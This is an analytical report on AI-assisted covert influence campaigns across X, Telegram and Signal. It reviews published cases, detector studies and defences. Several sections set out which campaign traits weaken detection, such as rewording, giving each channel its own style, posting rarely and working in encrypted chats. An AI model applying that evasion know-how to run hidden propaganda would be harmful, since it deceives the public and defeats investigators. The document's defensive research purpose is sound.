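In its November report *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), Graphika, a company that maps online networks and sells monitoring services, reviewed a larger set of nine campaigns that had used AI. The campaigns were producing content faster and on a larger scale, but its quality remained low. Judging by visible engagement, they reached few people outside their own networks.

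One of the nine, Falsos Amigos, consisted of 11 websites and 16 companion social-media accounts that spread articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN while hiding their origin. The AI-written summaries were flowery and full of emojis, a pattern also found in GPT-4o's imitations of Twitter users. Some of the images still had CGTN's logo on them, so better writing would not have hidden the source.

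Another operation, Sneer Review, ran accounts on X that supported China in some campaigns and opposed it in others, probably because a commercial operator was working for several clients. The accounts sometimes repeated the same comments from week to week. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suggest that the accounts failed to attract real users partly because their messages weren't credible and partly because the operation's infrastructure kept it from expanding to other platforms as it had on X. They don't discuss whether its posts would have suited those platforms.

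Two of the campaigns only partly fit the general finding. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubt that its audience was engaged, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But people often watch videos without commenting, so the network may have reached more real viewers than they imply. CopyCop, a Russian operation with more than 200 fake websites, got little engagement on its posts, yet a French government agency judged that it had very high visibility.

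The review is also a year old. Outlets published the Iranian operators' articles until October 2026, which suggests that AI can now help produce text good enough for some editors, although the same operators' social-media comments drew little or no engagement.

### Telegram users who wanted the bots gone

A fake account's posts can have the right format and still not fit the conversation. In late 2024, Graphika found more than 500 Telegram accounts that posed as ordinary people, such as Arab immigrants in the United States and citizens living near its southern border. They posted pro-Russian comments in other people's channels. A language model probably wrote the comments, since some accounts had accidentally published the instructions given to it, according to Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025).

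That December, a channel about migration from Latin America to the United States shared a video of a police raid in Lima in which an officer dressed as the Grinch, a Christmas villain. Within minutes, the network posted 28 comments, ignoring the joke and complaining angrily about the US government's priorities. Some of the comments mentioned Ukraine. The same accounts left 45 comments under a skincare advertisement, discussing the Israel-Hamas war and US immigration policy.

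Many of these comments could have seemed normal under a news story about immigration. PerQ receives only the text, so it would give them the same grade there as where they were actually posted, but a human reader would immediately notice that they were out of place.

Channel administrators deleted the operation's comments and banned its accounts, which users called bots. One member of a Russian group wrote, "I'm so fed up with the bots, where is the admin." Graphika quotes only this person and doesn't count the bans, so it's unclear how widespread the rejection was. It didn't end the operation, which was still active a year later.

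Graphika's analysts had other clues besides the strange comments. Accounts shared profile pictures, changed their profiles at the same time and used similar phrases. More suitable comments might have annoyed fewer people but would not have hidden the matching profiles.

### Why Signal is hard to assess

None of these cases provides evidence about influence operations on Signal. Phishing and account theft on the app count as influence operations only if the attacker then uses the account to sway people. Someone who poses as Signal's support staff to get a login code usually wants to read messages or take over the account.

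The absence of Signal from these cases is weak evidence that influence operations don't use it, because operations in private messages would leave few traces even if they were common. Suppose a stranger joins a Signal group of 200 parents under a false name and argues every few days against merging two schools. Neither Signal nor outside researchers can read the chat or check whether the same stranger has joined ten other groups. Investigators would probably learn about the stranger only if a member showed them the messages or the police searched someone's phone, and a parent who believed the stranger would have no reason to report anything.

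If nobody had infiltrated the group, outsiders would see exactly the same thing, which is nothing.

Model developers can sometimes see private conversations because an operator pastes them into the model. In one fraud described in the February report, the scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims on private messaging apps, so OpenAI could read what they pasted in. An influence operator who did this with Signal messages would leave a similar record, unless they ran an open-weight model instead.

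### The campaigns that nobody caught

Published cases are a poor sample of all campaigns because they include only those that someone noticed, investigated and chose to make public. If well-tailored campaigns are harder to find, they will be rare in the published record even if they are common.

Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 50 clumsy and 50 well tailored, and investigators catch 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the well-tailored ones. They find 30 clumsy campaigns and 5 well-tailored ones, so 86% of the known cases are clumsy. They would also find 86% if 86 of the 100 campaigns were clumsy and tailoring had no effect on detection. Graphika's finding that quality stayed low is compatible with either situation.

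The sources of the evidence also bias it. OpenAI mostly finds people who use ChatGPT, some of them carelessly, and operators who can run their own models need it less. Companies also have reasons to publish cases that reflect well on their investigators. Measures of reach are uncertain because platforms delete accounts, operators exaggerate to their bosses, and nobody knows how many followers are real. Even an accurate count of views would not show whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still considers that question unsettled.

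The dates in the reports show that exposure can take a long time. The Burke Institute's website had existed for 18 months when OpenAI described the campaign in August 2026. The first known article by one of the invented Iranian journalists appeared about 15 months before OpenAI exposed them. Until then, both operations were missing from the public record, although neither seems to have depended on posts that fit their platforms especially well.

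## Does tailoring make a campaign harder to detect across channels?

The concern about automatic tailoring rests on five premises:

1. Language models can tailor one message to many platforms cheaply.
2. Text detectors flag tailored text less often.
3. Versions made for different platforms share less wording, so they are harder to link to each other.
4. Investigators depend on shared wording and similar clues in the text.
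5. Operators will tailor their posts on a scale that matters.

If these premises are true, a campaign on X, Telegram and Signal could stay hidden as a whole even if someone noticed one of its posts. The argument doesn't need the premise about text detectors, because a flagged post doesn't expose a campaign unless investigators can also link the campaign's accounts to each other.

The concern goes back to the 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared. They thought language models would make campaigns harder to detect by looking for copied text, help propagandists who know little about their audience's language and culture, and make it cheaper to test messages on several platforms. They described their task as "inherently speculative".

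Researchers have since tested parts of this forecast. The claim that tailoring is cheap now has good support, at least in English, where even a small, free model did well in Macko's study and refused almost no requests. The evidence for the premise about text detectors is weaker. The true positive rate fell from 0.93 to 0.67 as the fit score rose, but differences between the models that wrote the texts could explain the drop.

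### One notice in three wordings

Suppose a village is holding a repair café, where volunteers fix people's broken things for free. A model might announce it like this on X:

> Broken toaster? Bring it to the repair café at the village hall, Saturday 10–1. Free! #RepairCafé

On Telegram, it has more room:

> Volunteers at the repair café will mend small appliances, clothes and bicycles in the village hall this Saturday from 10 am to 1 pm. Repairs are free, but donations towards tools are welcome.

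In a Signal group, a neighbour might write:

> Anyone else got a dead kettle? They're fixing things for nothing at the hall on Sat, I'm going about 11

All three are about the same event, but they share few words. A simple measure of overlap divides the number of distinct words that appear in both of two texts by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Identical texts score 100%.

| Versions compared | Words in both | Different words in total | Overlap | Share of the shorter text's words |
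|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Telegram | 9 | 41 | 22% | 56% |
| X and Signal | 3 | 33 | 9% | 19% |
| Telegram and Signal | 3 | 51 | 6% | 15% |

The X and Signal versions share only "at", "the" and "hall", and two of those appear in almost every English text.

Part of the drop comes from the difference in length. The X version has 16 distinct words and the Telegram version has 34, so the overlap could not exceed 16/34, or 47%, even if every word on X also appeared on Telegram. Investigators can correct for this by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the shorter text, as in the last column. The correction makes the X and Telegram versions look more alike, but the Signal message still looks unrelated.

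A model could also vary the wording without tailoring, by writing three versions of the notice for X alone, and those versions might overlap just as little. But operators who tailor their posts get varied wording as a side effect, even if they only want the posts to fit each platform.

A story can be tracked even when people reword it if it contains a name that is hard to replace. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who followed 11 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had spread on X. In one of them, Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Nobody had been mentioning Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, and the story is difficult to retell without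 the name, so the researchers could measure how far it had spread by counting posts that contained both names.

This only works if investigators already know the story and it contains such a word. A count also can't separate the campaign's accounts from people who believed the story and repeated it.

### Comparing posts by meaning

Embeddings let investigators look for posts that mean much the same thing in different words. Some embedding models also give a text and its translation similar lists of numbers. Such a model would probably rate the X and Telegram notices as similar. The Signal message is harder to match because it never mentions a repair café and leaves out the opening hours.

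Matching posts this way can easily link unrelated ones. "Free bike repairs at the scout hut, Saturday 10–1" would also look similar to the X notice, although a different group might be running it. During a war, thousands of unconnected people describe the same missile strike, so their posts could match too.

In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, analysts at CSIS, an American think tank, used a topic-grouping program and a version of Claude to sort Bluesky posts into three themes, one of which portrayed the war with Iran as Israel's choice. But the analysts started with accounts they already suspected of spreading Iranian disinformation. Comparing the posts' meaning helped them describe what those accounts were promoting, which is easier than finding unknown accounts.

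### Artificial campaigns among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors can find such accounts. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted in English or Russian between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

The researchers then added artificial campaigns to the data, each with 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the posts, which promoted vague rumours or claims about made-up organizations. None of the posts were published on Telegram. The researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign because they had created them, whereas investigators of real campaigns almost never have this information.

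Five detectors scored every channel by how much it had in common with others. The table gives their AUCs (0.5 is no better than guessing):

| What the detector compares | Where it works | Where it weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts with the same link: 1.00 | Posts without it: no better than guessing |
| Posting times | Channels that post almost together: 0.95–0.97 | Channels that don't: 0.42–0.54 |
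| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80; the smallest campaigns: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Campaigns that push their message often: 1.00 | Quiet campaigns: 0.87–0.94 |

Goldstein and colleagues were therefore right that rewording would remove copied text as a clue. But posts with little shared wording are not necessarily hard to link. The detector that compared meaning found every campaign that pushed its message often, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

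Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. The AUC was 0.94 when the channels only reworded a rumour and 0.87 when each channel also rewrote it in its own style. This difference is the study's best evidence about tailoring, although it concerns the style of a channel rather than a platform.

An investigator has to start at the top of the list, and even at an AUC of 0.94, the average campaign channel ranks below about 12 of the 195 ordinary channels (6%). At 0.87, it ranks below about 25. An investigator who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found one campaign channel if the campaign had only reworded its posts, and usually none if each channel had its own style.

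To catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign where each channel had its own style, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels. With 195 ordinary channels and 10 campaign channels, that means about 32 false alarms and 8 correct ones. For campaigns that pushed their message often, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of the ordinary channels.

The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels and 2% of Palestinian or Arab channels, but none of the eight Israeli ones. During the war between Israel and Iran, the detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels but only 8% of the Palestinian or Arab ones. The groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but they show that the choice of detector can determine which side's channels are wrongly flagged.

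Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted every real channel as ordinary. Their data include Russian state outlets and other channels that echo each other, so some of the false alarms may have been real coordination.

The researchers also built a simulated "twin" of the Telegram channels, in which one language model wrote the posts of 100 channels. Every detector failed to find campaigns placed in this simulation, and the AUC for similar meaning was only 0.57 to 0.61. This was mainly because the simulated channels were already about 40 times more alike than the real ones by the detector's own measure. The result is mostly a warning about simulations. But if many honest channel owners start using the same few models to write their posts, real channels could become more alike too, and campaigns would stand out less.

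Some of the simulated ordinary channels picked up and restated a campaign's claims, and the detector flagged several of these channels as part of the campaign. A detector that relies only on similar meaning can't distinguish a campaign's members from people the campaign has persuaded.

### Timing, links, forwards and accounts

Investigators can also link accounts by what they do, and often combine this evidence with wording. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that pro-Kremlin accounts and channels had spread identical or very similar messages about Moldova at short intervals, some within the same minute (*Pro-Kremlin actors exploit USAID scrutiny to destabilize Moldova’s pre-election landscape*, 2025). Tailoring would have changed the messages' wording but not when they were posted.

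However, simultaneous posts can have innocent causes. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) followed six Telegram channels that covered the war in Ukraine. Over a year, 21.5% of six-hour periods contained posts from all six channels. Some channels supported Russia and others Ukraine, but they were reacting to the same news.

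A shared link can connect posts on different platforms even when the posts have no words in common. The researchers cite a study by Cinus and colleagues, which used shared links and similar text to look for coordination across Facebook, X and Telegram before the 2024 US election. Popular links are weak evidence of coordination, since unconnected people may share the same article from a major newspaper.

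A forward on Telegram records which message it came from, so investigators don't have to infer the connection. But only about 10% of the messages in the TeleTwin data were forwards, and the record doesn't carry over to X. How quickly a message is forwarded isn't a reliable clue either, because about one in ten forwards followed the original within roughly two minutes.

A sudden, shared change of subject can also link accounts. Clemson University researchers linked at least 62 accounts on X, Bluesky and Instagram to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Fox News. The accounts belonged to three separate campaigns and posed as people from the Americas, England, Scotland or Ireland. When war broke out with Israel and the United States, all three campaigns turned to defending Iran, The Jerusalem Post reports. Even if the posts had fitted each platform perfectly, they would still have changed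 subject at the same time.

Having AI agents run the accounts wouldn't necessarily remove such traces. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. When the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, they formed denser connections, wrote more similar posts and reshared the same material more often, even though no one had told them how to coordinate. But their task was to spread a hashtag as widely as possible, so a campaign with a less visible goal might leave weaker traces.

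### Combining several signals

Since each clue can mislead, Antonakaki and Ioannidis combined four of them in their study of Telegram and Reddit. It covers six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, with 353,000 or 372,000 records, depending on which of the paper's totals is right. Each source receives a score:

score = ¼ × (H + B + R − D)

H is how similar the source's posts are in meaning, B is how much it posts in bursts, R is how many common phrases it shares with other channels, and D is how varied its vocabulary is. The researchers rescale each to run from 0 to 1, so the score can range from −0.25 to 0.75.

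Intel Slava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in four of six periods. Rybar, the Russian network from OpenAI's Fish Food case, had the most similar posts in most periods but scored lowest overall among the Telegram channels in all six. Rybar posts in Russian, so it shares almost no phrases with English channels. Russian words also take many forms, which makes Rybar's vocabulary look more varied than it is.

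Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single signal is enough. Their results support this but don't show that the combined score works. The researchers had no list of channels known to be coordinated, so nobody can tell whether Intel Slava's high score is correct. Rybar's low score could easily falsely reassure an investigator. The score also measures each source separately and isn't meant to link a particular Telegram channel to a particular Reddit account.

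Differences between platforms also cause problems. Members of a Reddit forum about defence had very similar posts simply because they all discussed military matters. The researchers recommend separate baselines for Telegram and Reddit. This makes sense, but it doesn't explain how to compare an account on one platform with an account on the other.

### Nobody sees all the evidence

If one company can see all of a campaign's accounts, there is a good argument that wording hardly matters, because the accounts' behaviour reveals the campaign. The argument is weaker for a campaign on several platforms, because the evidence is split between companies.

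DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, explains that a platform can see IP addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among its own accounts. Outside researchers can't see this data, but they can study activity across platforms. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X's records might show that the accounts were linked, but not what the same operators were doing on Telegram.

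Platforms often used to give independent researchers data on the accounts they had removed. DiResta's former team at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of removed accounts and other influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The team's evidence did not always support the platform's conclusion about who was responsible. DiResta writes that this work declined after its opponents recast it as censorship.

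It is therefore mostly outside investigators who depend on text. They have public posts, times and links, but no login records. If a campaign's posts on X and Telegram share neither a link nor a distinctive name, outsiders may have to match them by meaning, which produces false matches. Platforms depend less on text, and an AI developer that has the operators' requests may not need the public posts at all.

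### Personas as a clue

Fake accounts run by AI may be detectable because they are too consistent. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models write 11,520 replies to posts from a Reddit debating forum, using eight personas with different politics and manners, such as a sarcastic conservative. The persona affected the replies more than the model did. Olejnik suggests that defenders could look for accounts whose behaviour stays unusually stable from one subject to the next.

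Tailoring could weaken or strengthen persona consistency as a clue. A model that adapts its tone to each platform would look less rigid, but it might keep expressing the same opinions. Anyone who wanted to use persona consistency as evidence would first have to find out how consistent real people are, since a real person may also be sarcastic about everything from bin collections to foreign policy.

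### Whether operators will tailor on a large scale

The campaigns described in the previous section offer little clear evidence of tailoring to platforms, though well-tailored campaigns may have gone undetected. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents suggest a Chinese company, GoLaxy, has used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a Lawfare podcast, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles, which sounds more like adapting messages to people than to platforms.

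Simulations can show what might be technically possible. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated campaigns on a single social network with up to 100,000 ordinary users. In their main experiments, they compared runs with and without 1,000 campaign accounts among 10,000 ordinary users, and repeated each comparison 13 times. They measured how many users came into contact with the campaign and how far their simulated beliefs moved on a scale from 0 to 10:

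| Goal of the simulated campaign | Extra movement towards the goal |
|---|---|
| More trust in Russia | 0.13 |
| More support for eating insects | 0.13 |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.34 |

In the IO Factory simulation, about half of the users had some interaction involving a campaign account. The experiment did not test any detector, and it covered only one platform, so it couldn't test tailoring across several. The users' beliefs changed according to a formula the researchers chose, so the results are not estimates of real-world persuasion. IO Factory shows that software can run and record a campaign of this size in a simulation, but not whether real operators will take the trouble to fit every post to its platform.

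### Distribution and trust

A campaign that nobody detects still needs an audience. In October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks that had posted about the US midterm elections and that it had linked to China and Iran. According to DiResta, 84% of their 705,864 tweets got no likes. Tailoring the tweets to Twitter might have helped somewhat, but most of them seem to have had almost no readers to begin with.

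Operators can also buy an audience. DiResta's *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's newer influence campaigns use ads to reach millions of people. A story may also gain credibility from a source unrelated to a post's style. Before the November 2026 midterms, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about a Senate candidate in Texas. Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any social-media post could.

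Storm-1516 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that covert campaigns rarely reach anyone. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that in the week after each invented story about Zelenskyy appeared, an average of about 8% of the conversation about him on X concerned that story. But the campaign reached this share by using influencers to place the stories in communities that wanted to believe them, so its success also depended heavily on distribution.

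An account needs time to attract followers, and tailoring might help it avoid detection long enough to do so. The Clemson researchers warned that the Iranian accounts could have gained real influence if nobody had stopped them.

In October 2026, DiResta judged that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Better text could therefore make a campaign harder to detect without making it more effective.

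### What changes on Signal

Only a chat's members can read its messages on Signal, so neither Signal nor outside researchers can find a campaign there by looking for shared wording or shared meaning. How well a message is tailored therefore makes no difference to automatic detection on Signal. Antonakaki and Ioannidis list encrypted chats among the material missing from their data.

Tailoring could make members of a group chat less likely to notice a campaign. A stranger who posts a formal announcement in a group of 20 neighbours will probably make someone suspicious, while a casual remark about a kettle may not. If a member does pass on a suspicious message, investigators can compare it with public posts, but tailoring could make the connection harder to see. For example, only 3 of the 20 different words in the Signal notice about the repair café also appeared in the Telegram notice.

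### Defences and their costs

When evidence of a campaign is split between companies, the most direct remedy is for them to share it. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that, without help from AI developers, platforms would struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model. A developer may know that it generated a text, and a platform knows which account posted it. By combining this information, they can connect posts that look unrelated.

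The risk to privacy depends on what the companies share. Passing on every user's requests or login records would expose millions of innocent people in order to find a few operators. If X wrongly suspects a campaigner and shares that suspicion, the person might also lose accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It would be safer to share only links, account names and texts from completed investigations, and to require each company to check the evidence itself. Anyone who loses an account should be able to appeal.

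Platforms could also resume giving researchers data on removed accounts, which would let outsiders check who was behind a campaign and whether it reached anyone. The data would include posts by people the platform removed by mistake, so researchers would need to protect names and other personal details.

Detectors trained on text from each platform are less promising than their test scores suggest. In the TeleTwin study, a classifier trained on Telegram posts separated simulated posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. The model that wrote the simulated posts had seen examples of each channel's posts, but its imitations were still detectable. However, the classifier could also separate real posts from different months, with an AUC of about 0.66, so changes in subject probably explain part of its success. Earlier results also showed that detectors like this tend to do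 much worse on text from unfamiliar models or accounts.

Even an excellent detector of this kind would flag honest people who use AI to write or translate. Its developers would have to keep retraining it as models and customs change, and would need separate data for each language. Platforms could reasonably use it to decide which groups of accounts to examine, but not as grounds for removing anyone.

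Comparing posts by meaning deserves wider use because it finds campaigns that rewording would otherwise hide. Because of the false alarms in the Telegram data, a person should review every case before a platform acts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also recommend checking a detector's errors separately for each political community. A platform that publishes only an average error rate could miss that nearly all the mistakes fall on one side of a conflict.

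Goldstein and colleagues list a more drastic option, requiring proof that each account belongs to a real person. This would make fake accounts harder to create, whatever they post. But it could also force dissidents and whistleblowers to identify themselves, which is a serious risk given that a real person can still post for a hidden employer.

Laws in California and some other states require operators of automated accounts to disclose that they are bots. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that such rules offer limited protection against sophisticated AI systems, and a covert operator has good reason to ignore them. In October 2025, members of Congress asked platforms how common bots are. Publishing those totals would have almost no effect on users' privacy, but it wouldn't identify any particular campaign.

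On Signal, the realistic defence is for members to report suspicious accounts and for group administrators to screen new members. Scanning everyone's messages before encryption might catch some campaigns, but it would remove the privacy that people use Signal for. A member who shows investigators a suspicious message exposes only that conversation, although the report can still lead to a false accusation if the sender is innocent.
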